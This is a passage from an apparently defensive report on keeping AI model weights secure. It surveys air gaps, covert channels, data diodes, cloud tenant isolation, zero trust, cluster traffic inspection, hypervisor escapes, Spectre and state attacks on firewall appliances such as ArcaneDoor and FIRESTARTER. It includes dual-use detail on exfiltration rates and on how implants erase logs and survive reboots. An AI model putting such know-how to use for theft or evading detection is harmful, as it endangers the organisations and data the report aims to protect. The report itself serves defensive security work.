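Covert channels are therefore far more dangerous to keys and passwords than to model weights, although an attacker who has already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights may need only the key. The figures also describe a single computer, and a data centre has thousands. If an attacker could record the lights on 1,000 servers separately, each at the full rate, the 63 years would shrink to about 23 days. That would be hard to do, but an operator that caps outbound bandwidth still has to consider the combined rate of all the channels. Similar channels can link virtual machines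 that share a processor.

There is little evidence that spies use these methods. ESET found no actual or suspected case among the 17. It said that people had alleged such attacks, but nobody had published a peer-reviewed analysis of one. It advised operators to deal with USB drives first, which is sensible for most organisations. However, a slow signal that leaves no file would be harder to discover than an infected drive.

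The established defence against emanations is TEMPEST, a US government name for work on signals that equipment leaks unintentionally. Even without malware, a screen or cable can emit radio waves that reveal the data it is handling. TEMPEST measures include shielding equipment or whole rooms with metal, filtering power and signal lines, and keeping equipment that handles secrets a minimum distance from equipment that does not. Shielding can make a radio signal too weak to use outside the room, but it does not stop neighbouring computers inside from signalling to each other through heat. A phone inside the shield can also record a signal and then be carried out, so TEMPEST still depends on controlling what people bring in.

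### How a data diode works

In every incident in the table, the carrier was something people needed for their work. An air gap forces them to move data by hand, and an attacker can infect whatever they use to do it. A data diode replaces manual transfer in one direction. Its fibre has a transmitter at only one end, so even an attacker who controls the computers at both ends cannot send anything backwards along it.

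Most network software cannot use such a link directly because it expects replies. TCP, the protocol that carries most web and mail traffic, begins by asking the other computer to open a connection and waiting for its answer. It then sends numbered packets, waits for acknowledgements and repeats any packets that go missing. No answer can return through a diode, so the operator installs a proxy on each side, much as the early application gateways did:

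1. The source computer opens an ordinary TCP connection to the sending proxy, which acknowledges the packets and collects the file.
2. The sending proxy divides the file into numbered blocks, adds checksums and some redundant data, and transmits them at a rate that the other side can handle.
3. The receiving proxy checks the blocks, uses the redundant data to rebuild any that are missing, and reassembles the file.
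4. The receiving proxy opens a new TCP connection to the destination computer and delivers the file.

The sending proxy receives no confirmation that the file arrived. If too many blocks go missing, the receiving proxy can only raise an alarm on its own side, and someone has to arrange another transmission. Many operators prefer to send everything twice. A remote login or a chatbot cannot work through a single diode, because each needs an answer from the far end. Adding a second diode in the opposite direction would make both possible, but it would also restore a two-way path, and the operator would again depend on software to control what crosses it.

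Even a single diode does not block harmful content that travels in the permitted direction. A diode pointing into a classified network could have blocked Agent.btz's calls for instructions, but it would have let the worm in if an infected file had passed the checks. A diode pointing out of a plant could send readings to head office and block incoming commands, but Stuxnet needed no commands and did not come through the network. Langner says its creators bypassed data diodes and firewalls by infecting contractors.

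The main practical benefit of an inward diode is that it gives people an alternative to USB drives. The Pentagon's ban on these drives caused trouble because officers still had to move imagery and reports. An operator with a diode can close the USB ports and bring all imports through one place, where software scans files, checks digital signatures and converts documents into simpler formats. The software can miss an attack, but data still cannot leave through the diode. RAND's proposals for isolated AI data centres use diodes partly for this reason.

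### Myth or expensive obstacle

A list of successful attacks cannot show how often air gaps fail, because it leaves out networks that nobody managed to infect and infections that nobody has found. Critics sometimes call air gaps a myth, and Langner came close to this view when he wrote that emphasising them after Stuxnet showed a failure to understand the attack. He was right about entry, since code got in during every attack on the list.

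Supporters of air gaps argue that the gaps force attackers to spend far more time and money. All the malware in ESET's survey came from well-resourced, persistent groups, many of which researchers link to states. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet may have taken five to ten main developers six months, not counting testers and managers. The attackers also compromised two companies' digital certificates to make the program look legitimate. Langner thought they must have tested it on working centrifuges filled with uranium gas.

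Much of this expense, however, came from sabotaging centrifuges undetected. Crossing the air gap needed a contractor's laptop or a USB stick, and the Agent.btz attack used an old worm to do it. Langner expected later attackers to choose easier targets, such as power stations, whose standard equipment would let them reuse the same methods without a state's resources.

Air gaps more clearly hindered attackers once their code was inside. No one could show that Agent.btz had delivered any secrets. Stuxnet's creators had to plan every step in advance, and spies had to wait for someone to carry a drive back. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at ESET, describes air-gapping as extra protection but "not a silver bullet", and says it does not make up for outdated systems or careless employees.

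How well an air gap protects model weights depends heavily on whether the attacker has someone who can carry data out. A remote attacker limited to the fastest channel in the table of experiments, on one computer, would need decades to extract a terabyte. Someone who can plug in a portable drive and leave with it could take that much in an afternoon.

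## Why cloud and AI clusters moved their boundaries into software, 2006 to 2024

An air gap suits an organisation that owns its computers and can afford to leave some idle, but cloud computing depends on customers sharing computers. In August 2006 Amazon began renting out virtual machines by the hour, which allowed programs from unrelated companies to run on the same physical server. Nobody could separate these programs with cabling or a firewall box, because they were inside one machine.

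Organisations that adopted virtual machines first tried to keep the old separation by putting applications with different levels of sensitivity on different servers, sometimes in different racks, and using firewall rules to control the traffic between them. Chandramouli (2016), in the NIST guide *Secure Virtual Network Configuration for Virtual Machine (VM) Protection*, considered this arrangement simple to configure and monitor. But it wasted capacity, because a server reserved for sensitive work could not take on ordinary work when it had room, and a virtual machine could move only to another server of the same level. Separate computers had caused similar waste at the US Air Force in the 1970s. A cloud provider that reserved a server for every small customer would lose most of the savings from sharing.

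### How tenants share one server

A hypervisor keeps tenants (customers who share equipment) apart mainly by controlling memory. Each virtual machine uses its own memory addresses, starting at zero. The processor converts each address to a location in the server's real memory using a table that the hypervisor maintains. If no entry in one tenant's table leads to another tenant's memory, the first tenant's programs have no address for it. A similar table restricts devices that read memory directly, such as network cards and accelerators. The hardware applies these tables, but the boundary is a software one because the hypervisor writes them.

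Tenants also need a network, so the hypervisor gives each virtual machine a virtual network card and connects the cards to a virtual switch. This program forwards packets among the virtual machines on the server and to the physical network. Filtering rules apply at each virtual card. Amazon calls a set of these rules a security group. A security group is stateful, so it admits replies to permitted connections. Its rules can refer to another group instead of an address.

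Suppose a company runs a website on one virtual machine and its customer database on another:

| Security group | Incoming connections allowed | Outgoing connections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Web | From anywhere, port 443 (encrypted web traffic) | To the Database group, port 5432 |
| Database | From the Web group, port 5432 | None |

The company can add 50 more web servers to the Web group without changing a rule. If both machines happen to run on the same server, a query to the database takes this route:

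1. The web machine sends a packet through its virtual network card.
2. The hypervisor checks the packet against the Web group's outgoing rules.
3. The virtual switch looks up the destination and finds it on the same server.
4. The hypervisor checks the packet against the Database group's incoming rules.
5. The virtual switch delivers the packet to the database machine.

The packet never reaches a physical network card or a cable, so a firewall at the data centre's entrance has no chance to block it. An operator can force the packet out to a physical firewall and back, a detour that engineers call hairpinning. Chandramouli listed the costs of this detour, which include extra delay and the error-prone work of updating the firewall by hand whenever a virtual machine moves. He compared it with two kinds of virtual firewall:

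| Where the firewall runs | Route between two virtual machines on one server | What happens when a machine moves |
|---|---|---|
| A separate box | Out to the physical network and back | Someone has to update the box |
| Its own virtual machine | Through the firewall's machine, on the same server | The rules stay behind unless someone recreates them |
| The hypervisor | Through a filter beside each virtual network card | The rules move with the machine |

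Filtering in the hypervisor also removes a weakness of Bellovin's distributed firewall, in which an attacker who took over a computer could switch off its filter. A hypervisor's filter runs outside the virtual machine, so an attacker who fully controls the virtual machine still cannot change the rules without breaking into the hypervisor or the system that manages it.

By default, a new Amazon security group blocks every incoming connection and allows every outgoing one. This is convenient and helps to keep intruders out, but it does not stop a program already inside from sending data out until an administrator narrows the outgoing rules.

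### Controllers that rewrite the rules

A large data centre has thousands of virtual switches, too many to set up one at a time. *Network Virtualization in Multi-tenant Datacenters* (Koponen, Amidon and colleagues, 2014) reported that the researchers' customers could usually set up new virtual machines within minutes, while the matching network changes could take months. Administrators had to configure many devices individually and constantly risked making mistakes. Most of the researchers worked for VMware, which sold a product to solve this problem, but their system was already in use at dozens of sites.

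The remedy was software-defined networking, which Blenk, Basta and colleagues (2015) define as separating the equipment that forwards packets from the system that decides where they go, and having a central controller make those decisions. In VMware's design, a small cluster of controllers calculates the rules for the whole data centre and sends each virtual switch the ones it needs.

Each tenant gets a virtual network with its own layout and addresses. Two tenants can both use the address 10.0.0.5 without conflict, because the virtual switch identifies a packet's tenant by the virtual network card it came from, which the tenant cannot fake. The controllers restrict every forwarding rule to packets that belong to the right virtual network, and they limit the rule's actions so that it cannot pass those packets into another tenant's network. A tenant's careless rule can therefore expose only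 its own machines.

If the destination is on another server, the sending switch wraps the packet in an outer packet addressed to that server. This is called a tunnel. The physical network handles the outer packet as ordinary traffic between two servers and needs no information about the tenants. Tunnels also allow far more separate networks than the older method, the virtual LAN (VLAN). VLANs label traffic with a 12-bit number, enough for about 4,000 networks, while VXLAN, a widely used tunnel format, has a 24-bit label, enough for about 16 million.

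When a virtual machine moves to a different server, the controllers install its rules on the new server's virtual switch and redirect the other servers' tunnels, so the boundary moves with the machine without any recabling.

In this design the sending server makes almost all the decisions. It marks each tunnelled packet with the result, and the receiving server delivers the packet accordingly. This is efficient, but each server relies on the other servers' hypervisors. An attacker who took over one hypervisor could skip its checks and try to send packets marked as already approved.

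The controllers are an even better target, since they can rewrite the rules everywhere. Although his guide was otherwise about replacing physical separation with software, Chandramouli recommended both encrypting the traffic that manages hypervisors and carrying it over separate physical network cards and connections. Separate cables stop a tenant's machine from sending packets to the management system over the ordinary network, but they do not help if an attacker takes over an administrator's computer.

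### Microsegmentation

Once every virtual machine has its own filter, an operator can divide a network into much smaller parts. This is called microsegmentation, and it is meant to limit lateral movement, in which an attacker who has taken over one machine uses it to reach others.

If 1,000 machines sit behind a single firewall, each can try to connect to the other 999, which gives an attacker 999,000 possible one-way connections to exploit. If each machine needs to contact only five others, microsegmentation can cut these to 5,000, about 0.5 per cent of the original number. The attacker can still move along the permitted connections, and a short chain of them may lead to something valuable. But each step requires a flaw in a service that the most recently compromised machine is allowed to contact, and attempts to go elsewhere show up in the logs.

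CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) describes microsegmentation rules that use attributes such as the requester's identity as well as network addresses. An operator can enforce these rules in a network device, an operating system, a database or an application. A 2022 instruction from the White House budget office requires US civilian agencies to isolate their systems so that an attacker who compromises one cannot easily move to another. CISA warns that microsegmentation does not replace other defences or the routine work of fixing vulnerabilities and tracking equipment.

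Most of the difficulty is also in that routine work, because someone has to find out which connections each application needs before blocking the rest. Users complain at once when a rule is too narrow and stops their application, but a rule that is too broad causes no visible problem, so permissions tend to accumulate.

### BeyondCorp and zero trust

Microsegmentation still leaves open how a system should treat a request from a permitted machine. Google's answer, for its own staff, was to stop giving requests extra trust for coming from the office network. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) argued that companies should assume an internal network is as dangerous as the public internet. Google moved its internal applications onto the internet, behind a proxy that checks the user and the device.

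Their example is an engineer who opens a tool for reviewing code:

1. The engineer's laptop presents a certificate that identifies it in Google's inventory of devices.
2. The proxy does not recognise the user, so it sends the engineer to a login service, which checks a password and a second proof of identity and issues a short-lived token.
3. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to the engineering group, that Google manages the laptop, and that both have a high enough trust level.
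4. If every check succeeds, the proxy passes the request to the application. It repeats the checks for each later request.

Trust levels can change. A laptop that has missed a recent security update may lose access to sensitive tools until its owner installs the update. Engineers go through the same process whether they are in a café or the office, and they don't need a special connection to a private network in either place.

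Before moving employees to BeyondCorp, Google put software on their devices to test whether their traffic would comply with the new rules. It first identified devices on which more than 99.9 per cent of the traffic had complied for 30 days. If the share was above 99.99 per cent, the software began to block forbidden traffic, and the device had to work under that restriction for another 30 days. Google later reported that most of its staff used BeyondCorp every day. The project covered employees' access to company applications, which is a narrower task than controlling the traffic between servers in a data centre.

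John Kindervag, then at the research company Forrester, had already named the broader idea zero trust. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, turned the idea into a NIST guide that US agencies still use. They traced it to the Jericho Forum and defined its aim as making accurate decisions about each access request, and granting only the privileges needed, on "a network viewed as compromised".

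NIST's "Zero Trust Architecture" describes a model with three parts. A policy engine decides whether to grant a request, using information about the user, the device, the resource and current threats. A policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection. A policy enforcement point in the connection's path lets traffic through or blocks it.

The guide compares an enforcement point to airport security. After the checkpoint, passengers mix freely in the departure area, and the airport treats them all as equally trustworthy. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to the aircraft to shrink that area. For model weights, this would mean a check at the storage system every time a program requests the file, even if the program has already passed other checks.

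The principles have two limits that matter for AI companies. First, someone with a valid account and an approved laptop can still take whatever that account is allowed to read. Rose and colleagues gave the example of an attacker who uses a personnel officer's credentials and computer to open the employee database. The system may detect such an attacker through unusual behaviour, but only after it has learned what is usual. Second, the principles do not fully apply to the public. A chatbot provider can make its customers log in, but it cannot inspect their computers or insist that they install updates.

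Rose and colleagues considered a physical alternative, in which an organisation denies all network access to a resource and lets people use it only from a directly connected terminal. They thought this would be disproportionately restrictive in most cases and could stop people from doing their work. Their judgement was about government agencies in general, and it allows exceptions such as a single file that cost $100 million to produce.

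### Why AI training leaves little room for inspection

AI clusters inherited these methods from the cloud, but their internal traffic is very different. A large training run divides one model and its data among thousands of accelerators. After each round of calculation, the accelerators exchange and combine their results. In the usual synchronised method, none can start the next round until it has received the results it needs. They communicate over a fabric, a dense network with many parallel paths, designed to carry traffic at full speed between any two servers.

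Ordinary networking would waste much of that speed. When a server receives a normal packet, its operating system handles the packet and copies the data to the program that needs it. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) removes this work:

1. A program registers an area of its memory with the network card and receives a key for it.
2. It gives the key and the memory address to a program on another server.
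3. The other server's network card sends data with that key and address.
4. The receiving card checks the key and writes the data directly into memory, including an accelerator's memory on suitable hardware.

The transfer bypasses the receiving server's main processor and operating system, so a firewall running in that operating system cannot filter it.

An operator could put inspection in the path instead, but the capacity needed is enormous. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with one 400-gigabit port each, the total port capacity is:

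100,000 × 400 gigabits per second = 40 petabits per second

If a large firewall can apply simple rules to 2 terabits per second, roughly the manufacturers' rating for their biggest models, covering the full capacity would take 20,000 of them. Inspecting the contents of packets is slower. At 0.5 terabits per second, it would take 80,000 large firewalls, almost one for every accelerator. APNIC notes that even ordinary companies inspect only selected traffic this deeply, because checking every packet takes too much computing power.

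Average traffic is lower than port capacity. If it were a steady quarter of that capacity, 5,000 firewalls would be enough. But the accelerators tend to send data at the same moment and then calculate while the network is quiet, so equipment sized for the average would delay every exchange.

Inspecting traffic between accelerators also adds delay. In one common method for combining results, the accelerators form a ring and pass partial sums around it. With N accelerators, this takes 2(N − 1) consecutive steps. A ring of 1,000 needs 1,998 steps, so an inspection that added 10 microseconds to each would add about 20 milliseconds to every exchange. Cluster designers can reduce the delay by using methods with fewer steps, or by having the accelerators calculate and communicate at the same time.

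Irregular delays are harder to hide. If a security check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of holding up an accelerator in any round, about ten accelerators in a cluster of 100,000 will be late each round. The chance that none is late is about 1 in 22,000, so a pause that is rare on any one server slows nearly every round for the whole cluster. In *Secure the AI Factory*, Huffaker (2026) criticises security programs that run on the servers for the same reason. He works for Akamai, which sells an alternative, but the arithmetic supports his point where training is tightly synchronised.

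The result, he says, can be "the most expensive flat network" a company has ever built. In a flat network, almost any machine can contact any other, so an attacker who takes over one training server may be able to reach the rest. Operators have cheaper ways to divide a fabric. Its switches can keep groups of servers apart by checking a few fields in each packet's header, in hardware and at full speed. Network cards with their own processors can apply finer rules. Neither method examines the contents of the traffic, and both depend on software to set the rules.

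### The much smaller flow at the entrance

The argument against inspection applies to the fabric, but north-south traffic is far smaller, especially for a service that handles text. Suppose the same 100,000 accelerators each produce 1,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token. Together they would send 400 megabytes, or 3.2 gigabits, per second. Even if formatting, encryption and packet headers multiplied this by 50, the total would be 160 gigabits per second, or 1/250,000 of the fabric's capacity. One large firewall could inspect that much traffic in depth.

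Images, video and imports of training data would raise the figure, though 100 terabytes a day averages only about 9 gigabits per second. A training run that spans several sites is a bigger exception, because the links between sites carry part of the fabric's traffic across the boundary at speeds that again make deep inspection difficult.

Most AI data centres can therefore strictly check traffic on their outside connections, whatever they decide about internal traffic. The technical objection to inspecting east-west traffic does not justify leaving the outside connections unguarded.

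### What software rules do well

A software rule can let the program that runs a model read the weights while blocking a monitoring program on the same server from reading them, a separation that cabling cannot provide. The rule can also require a named user, an approved device and a current job, and it can expire when the job ends.

Operators can change software rules quickly. If someone discovers a flaw in a storage service, a controller can block access to that service on thousands of servers within minutes. Unlike a physical gap between networks, software filters can also record each connection they allow or refuse, which lets investigators reconstruct what an intruder did.

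These benefits explain why physical separation could not simply replace software boundaries in a shared data centre. They exist because someone with the right access can change software boundaries remotely, which also makes those boundaries fragile.

### Misconfiguration and stolen control

The most common failures need no sophisticated attack. In 2019 an intruder copied the personal details of about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from the American bank Capital One, which kept them in Amazon's cloud. Prosecutors said that she had exploited a misconfigured firewall. She obtained credentials held by the firewall program and used them to read the bank's stored files. The storage system returned the data because the credentials were valid, and neither the hypervisor nor the encryption had failed.

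Central control reduces some mistakes because administrators no longer type the same rule into hundreds of devices, but a wrong rule can now spread to every device the controller manages. Rose and colleagues warned that an administrator who can change the policy engine's rules may disrupt the whole organisation by accident, and that an attacker who compromises the policy administrator can open connections that the rules should forbid. If either component goes offline, legitimate users may lose access. The guide mainly recommends logging and auditing every change and running the components in several places.

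An attacker can also attack the system that proves identity. In 2023 a group that Microsoft linked to China obtained one of the company's signing keys and used it to forge login tokens, which let the group read email at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. The forged tokens passed the checks because Microsoft's software accepted the key as genuine. A US government review board reported the following year that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

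Attackers can also get in through software agents that have administrative powers. Rose and colleagues noted in 2020 that such an agent may face weaker identity checks than a person, and that an attacker could trick it into granting access.

### Hypervisor and container escapes

In an escape, a program breaks out of its virtual machine or container and gains control of the host (the physical server underneath). It can then reach the other tenants on that server and may be able to disable the virtual switch's filters.

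A hypervisor is hard to escape from if it exposes little code to its tenants, but in practice hypervisors have to imitate many devices, which exposes more code. In 2015 the security company CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM, a flaw in code that imitated a floppy-disk controller. The code dated from 2004, and the widely used hypervisors Xen and KVM relied on it. An attacker inside a virtual machine might have been able to take over the host, even if no one had ever used a floppy disk on it. CrowdStrike knew of no attacks that had exploited the flaw before the disclosure.

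Containers give attackers more openings because the programs in them share the host's operating system. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, although any one server runs only some of them. Unlike Rushby's small kernel, Linux is too big to check completely.

AI work adds components of its own, such as NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the company's accelerators. Many AI cloud services depend on it. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a critical flaw in versions up to 1.17.7, which NVIDIA fixed in July 2025. The flaw also affected the GPU Operator, a related tool for managing clusters, up to version 25.3.0. It let a malicious container take full control of the host. On a server that several customers shared, the container's owner could then have read or altered the other customers' data and models.

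A provider can add a second boundary by running each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine. An attacker who escapes from a container then controls only that customer's virtual machine. The firewall at the network's entrance does little to stop this attack, because customers are allowed to upload containers.

### Spectre and shared processors

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that can read another program's memory without breaking any of the rules described so far. Spectre exploits the way fast processors work ahead. When a program reaches a point where it could continue in two ways, the processor predicts which way it will go and starts on that path. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results.

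The discarded work leaves some traces, such as data it may have loaded into the cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same processor share. An attacker can train the processor to make a wrong prediction that causes it to read a secret, then time their own memory accesses to find out what is in the cache and recover the secret a little at a time.

Spectre exploits elapsed time, which Rushby's conditions for isolation left out. It can leak secrets even when the hypervisor's memory tables are correct, because the fault lies in how the processor behaves.

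Researchers at Google showed that a program inside a virtual machine could read the host's memory at about 1,500 bytes per second on one combination of processor and software. At that rate, reading a terabyte of weights would take about 21 years, but reading a 32-byte encryption key would take about 0.02 seconds once the attacker had located it. The attack also does not readily reach the accelerators' own memory, where weights are held most of the time.

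Processor makers and software developers responded with changes that block known versions of the attack, often with some loss of speed, but researchers keep finding new variants. Avoiding shared processors is a more complete defence against a hostile tenant. Cloud providers rent out whole servers at a higher price, and large AI customers often take them anyway because one training job can use every accelerator inside. These customers still share the provider's network, storage and management systems with other tenants.

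## Attacks on firewall appliances, 2019 to 2026

Cloud providers and many other organisations still put a firewall appliance where their network meets the internet, even though filters can now run in hypervisors and network cards. A separate appliance helps only if it is harder to break into than the servers behind it, and attackers have broken into thousands of these appliances since 2019.

Security agencies classify firewalls, VPN (virtual private network) gateways, routers and load balancers as edge devices. A VPN gateway lets remote employees reach the internal network over an encrypted connection. Firewall appliances often include a VPN gateway.

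### What a firewall box offers an intruder

In 1990, the inner machine of AT&T's gateway offered only three services to the outer one. A modern appliance does much more. The Record's *CISA* (2026) describes Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA), which is popular with governments and large companies, as a firewall that also blocks some intrusions, handles spam and checks for viruses. An appliance that includes a VPN needs a login page that anyone on the internet can reach. A flaw in the program behind that page can give an attacker control of the machine that enforces the firewall rules.

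An intruder who controls a firewall appliance can enter the internal network directly and can reroute, alter or monitor traffic, according to Cisco's threat research group, Talos (2024). A VPN gateway also decrypts employees' connections and checks their passwords. CISA, quoted by the security training organisation SANS, cited these devices' "integrations with identity management systems" as one reason attackers want them.

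Break-ins are also hard to notice. Companies run monitoring programs on their laptops and servers, but appliance makers usually don't let customers install software on their devices. Tenable (2025), which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, notes that the makers of monitoring programs struggle to cover edge devices. Customers therefore have to rely on the appliance's own logs and diagnostic commands, which an intruder can alter.

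### From VPN flaws to mass break-ins, 2019 to 2024

In 2019 and early 2020, criminals and state-backed groups exploited flaws in remote-access products from Pulse Secure, Fortinet and Citrix. Pulse Secure had released a fix in April 2019. A year later, CISA warned that attackers were still getting into organisations that had installed the fix, using passwords stolen before it was installed.

The largest known espionage campaign of this kind targeted Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls. Dutch authorities reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had broken into at least 20,000 of them worldwide in 2022 and 2023. The hackers used a flaw that they had known about for at least two months before Fortinet announced it, and they had broken into about 14,000 devices by then. The program they installed on some of the devices survived reboots and software updates. One victim was the Dutch defence ministry,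 where the intruders reached a research network with fewer than 50 users. The ministry had separated that network from its others, which limited the damage.

In January 2024, CISA gave US civilian agencies about two days to disconnect VPN gateways made by Ivanti, the company that had bought Pulse Secure. Attackers were exploiting flaws in the gateways faster than Ivanti could supply fixes. CISA also used Ivanti products, and intruders got into two of its systems.

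### ArcaneDoor

Early in 2024 a customer told Cisco about suspicious activity on the customer's ASA firewalls. The investigation uncovered ArcaneDoor, an espionage campaign against a small number of government networks around the world. Cisco Talos traced the attackers' servers back to November 2023 and found signs that they had been testing their tools since July 2023. Talos concluded with high confidence that a state was behind the campaign, but could not establish how the attackers first got in.

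They used two programs. The first ran only in the firewall's memory. It copied the configuration, captured passing traffic and let the attackers open VPN connections without a valid login. It sometimes turned off logging. If an investigator tried to save the memory for analysis, the program rebooted the firewall, which erased the evidence. The second program gave the attackers a way back in. Each time the firewall shut down, the program saved a copy of itself where the firewall would run it at the next start.

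The same group returned in 2025, using zero-day flaws, which attackers exploit before the maker has released a fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *ArcaneDoor Threat Actor Resurfaces in Continued Attacks Against Cisco Firewalls* reported that the attacks struck devices with VPN web services switched on. The attackers also altered the read-only memory that holds a firewall's start-up code, so rebooting or upgrading the device did not remove them.

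The US government responded with CISA's *ED 25-03*, an emergency directive that it issued on 25 September 2025. CISA called the campaign widespread and set these deadlines for civilian agencies:

- By the end of 26 September, send CISA a copy of the memory of every public-facing ASA box, and install Cisco's fixes on the devices that would stay in service.
- By 30 September, permanently disconnect models that Cisco had stopped supporting.
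- By 2 October, report every affected product on their networks.

Agencies that found a break-in had to disconnect the firewall from the network but leave it running, presumably to preserve the evidence in its memory.

CISA noted that Secure Boot, which checks the maker's digital signature on low-level software when a device starts, would have detected the altered start-up code. Cisco's Firepower firewalls had Secure Boot, but in April 2026 CISA and its British counterpart described FIRESTARTER, a program that the group had hidden in them by another method. According to Cisco (2026), the program sat in the base operating system under the firewall software and survived the fixes of September 2025.

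At one US agency, the attackers installed FIRESTARTER before that September's directive and used it to return in March 2026 without exploiting the original flaws again. The Record reported that they had access to administrators' credentials, certificates and private keys on the device, and also used the accounts of former or inactive users. CISA discovered the break-in when its own monitoring programme detected suspicious connections on the agency's firewall. CISA has not named a country, but sources told Wired in 2024 that the campaign appeared to align with China's interests.

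The normal shutdown and reboot commands do not remove FIRESTARTER, but unplugging the device does. An intruder who controls the software can influence how the device reboots, whereas a sudden loss of power probably gives the program no chance to save itself. Cisco prefers that customers erase the device and reinstall its software, because unplugging it can corrupt the disk. After a confirmed break-in, Cisco recommends replacing every password, certificate and key.

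FIRESTARTER did not affect the virtual versions of the same firewalls, which run on a customer's ordinary servers, although those versions also needed the September fixes. The separate hardware therefore gave the attackers a hiding place that the virtual versions lacked.

CISA also issued an order with longer deadlines in February 2026, Binding Operational Directive 26-02, on edge devices whose makers no longer supply security fixes. Federal agencies must list these devices and replace them within 12 to 18 months, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). The order will remove many easy targets, but Cisco still supported most of the models that FIRESTARTER infected.

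### How many breaches involve edge devices

Figures on exploited flaws cover every kind of software, so they can exaggerate the role of firewalls. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, found that 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on investigations by its security company Mandiant, gives 32 per cent.

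Network devices played a part in a much smaller share of breaches. Verizon puts the share at 5 per cent, up from 1.5 per cent, according to Eclypsium (2026), which sells protection for such devices.

| Measure | Result | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with an exploited flaw (Verizon) | 31% | About 20,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, excluding employees' errors and misuse |
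| Intrusions that began with an exploited flaw (Google Cloud) | 32% | Mandiant's 2025 investigations that identified how the attacker got in |
| Breaches involving VPNs, firewalls, routers or switches (Verizon, cited by Eclypsium) | 5% | Breaches in Verizon's 2026 edition |
| Edge devices and VPNs as the target (Verizon's 2025 edition, cited by SecurityWeek) | 22% | Breaches in which an attacker exploited a flaw |

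The rise from 1.5 to 5 per cent is partly artificial, because Verizon had previously classed remote-access devices as servers. In the 2025 edition, 20 per cent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, and 22 per cent of those flaws were in edge devices, so edge devices were the way in for roughly 4.4 per cent of all breaches that year. The categories do not match exactly, but this suggests that much of the rise came from the new classification. The earlier rise in edge devices' share of exploited flaws, from 3 to 22 per cent, is too large to be explained so easily by reclassification.

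Attackers still often break in through other software. The three flaws they exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 cases were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, according to the news aggregator Particle News (2026). These statistics don't measure how likely a given firewall is to fail. That would require knowing how many firewalls are in use and how many break-ins have gone undetected.

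For an AI company worried about spies, the time before a breach is discovered may matter more than the share of breaches. The median in Mandiant's cases was 14 days overall but 122 days for espionage. In 122 days, a thief could take a terabyte of model weights by sending an average of 0.76 megabits per second, which would be hard to notice among the many gigabits per second that a large AI service sends to its users.

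### How long patching takes

Verizon measured patching against CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, using data from more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025, organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of the catalogued flaws found on their systems, down from 38 per cent the year before. They left 16 per cent unfixed and fixed the rest on only some machines. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, up from 32.

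The typical organisation also had more such flaws to fix, 16 compared with 11 in 2024. In a separate set of more than a billion records, 60 to 70 per cent of cases were still open a week after detection in every year from 2022 to 2025. Verizon suggests this may be close to the limit of what organisations can do. AI could add to the workload by finding more flaws. Eclypsium reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 271 in Mozilla's Firefox browser during testing with the company.

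These figures cover all kinds of software. Organisations seem to take edge devices more seriously, since they fully fixed about 54 per cent of a selected group of edge-device flaws, according to SecurityWeek's account of the 2025 edition of Verizon's report. But quick patching does not prevent zero-day attacks, and it did not remove FIRESTARTER from firewalls already infected.

### The case for a box that does very little

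Pat Opet, head of security at JPMorganChase, said in a 2026 speech that the devices meant to be a company's frontline defence were "becoming our greatest weakness". These devices contained half of the critical flaws the bank had dealt with in the previous year. He blamed the old and opaque designs of commercial devices.

This is a better argument for simplifying the appliance than for removing it. Most attacks are opportunistic, and many rely on old flaws. Verizon studied 991 catalogued flaws that attackers had tried to exploit in the previous year and found that attackers were trying almost half of them nearly every day. Four-fifths of the flaws tried that often had been made public before 2024. A firewall that admits traffic to only a few services keeps these attempts from reaching the other services, whether or not those are patched. Breach statistics leave out blocked attempts, so they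 can't be used to measure how often this works.

An operator can remove many of the weaknesses in these campaigns by setting up the box differently:

- It runs no VPN and has no login page on the internet. The attackers of 2025 entered through the VPN's web server, so a box without one would not have given them that route. Employees still need remote access, which can run on another machine.
- Administrators can reach its settings only from a separate management network.
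- It blocks outgoing connections unless a rule permits them.
- It sends its log to another machine as events happen, so an intruder cannot later erase what that machine has already received.

Because a firewall's log is independent of the servers behind it, investigators can use it when an intruder has altered records on those servers. The log is no longer reliable once the intruder controls the firewall, so a second device has to monitor the firewall's own traffic, as in CISA's monitoring. Cisco Talos also advises treating gaps in the log and unexpected reboots as suspicious.

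### A box compared with a cloud firewall

Customers do not have to patch a cloud firewall, but anyone who gains enough access to the cloud account can change the firewall's rules. SecurityWeek reports that exploited flaws accounted for only 6 per cent of the cloud break-ins Mandiant investigated, compared with 23 per cent for voice phishing (deceiving employees by telephone) and 16 per cent for stolen credentials.

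Mistakes in cloud accounts can also last longer than flaws in software. Verizon found that correcting half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in cloud accounts run by companies' suppliers took almost eight months.

| | Firewall box with few services | Cloud firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Who repairs flaws in the filter | The customer, once the maker releases a fix | The provider |
| Who can change the rules | Someone who can reach the management network and log in | Anyone with the right cloud credentials, often from any location |
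| Outgoing traffic | Blocked by default, if the operator sets it up that way | Often allowed by default, as with Amazon's security groups |
| Log | On a separate machine that the customer controls | With the provider; an administrator of the account may be able to switch it off |
| Traffic between virtual machines on one server | Usually never reaches the box | Filtered at each virtual network card |
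| Likeliest way to fail | A flaw in the box | A stolen account or an overly broad rule |

Customers of a cloud service may also depend on firewall appliances they never see. In April 2026, FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, gave providers six days to check for affected Cisco firewalls and report their findings (FedRAMP, 2026).

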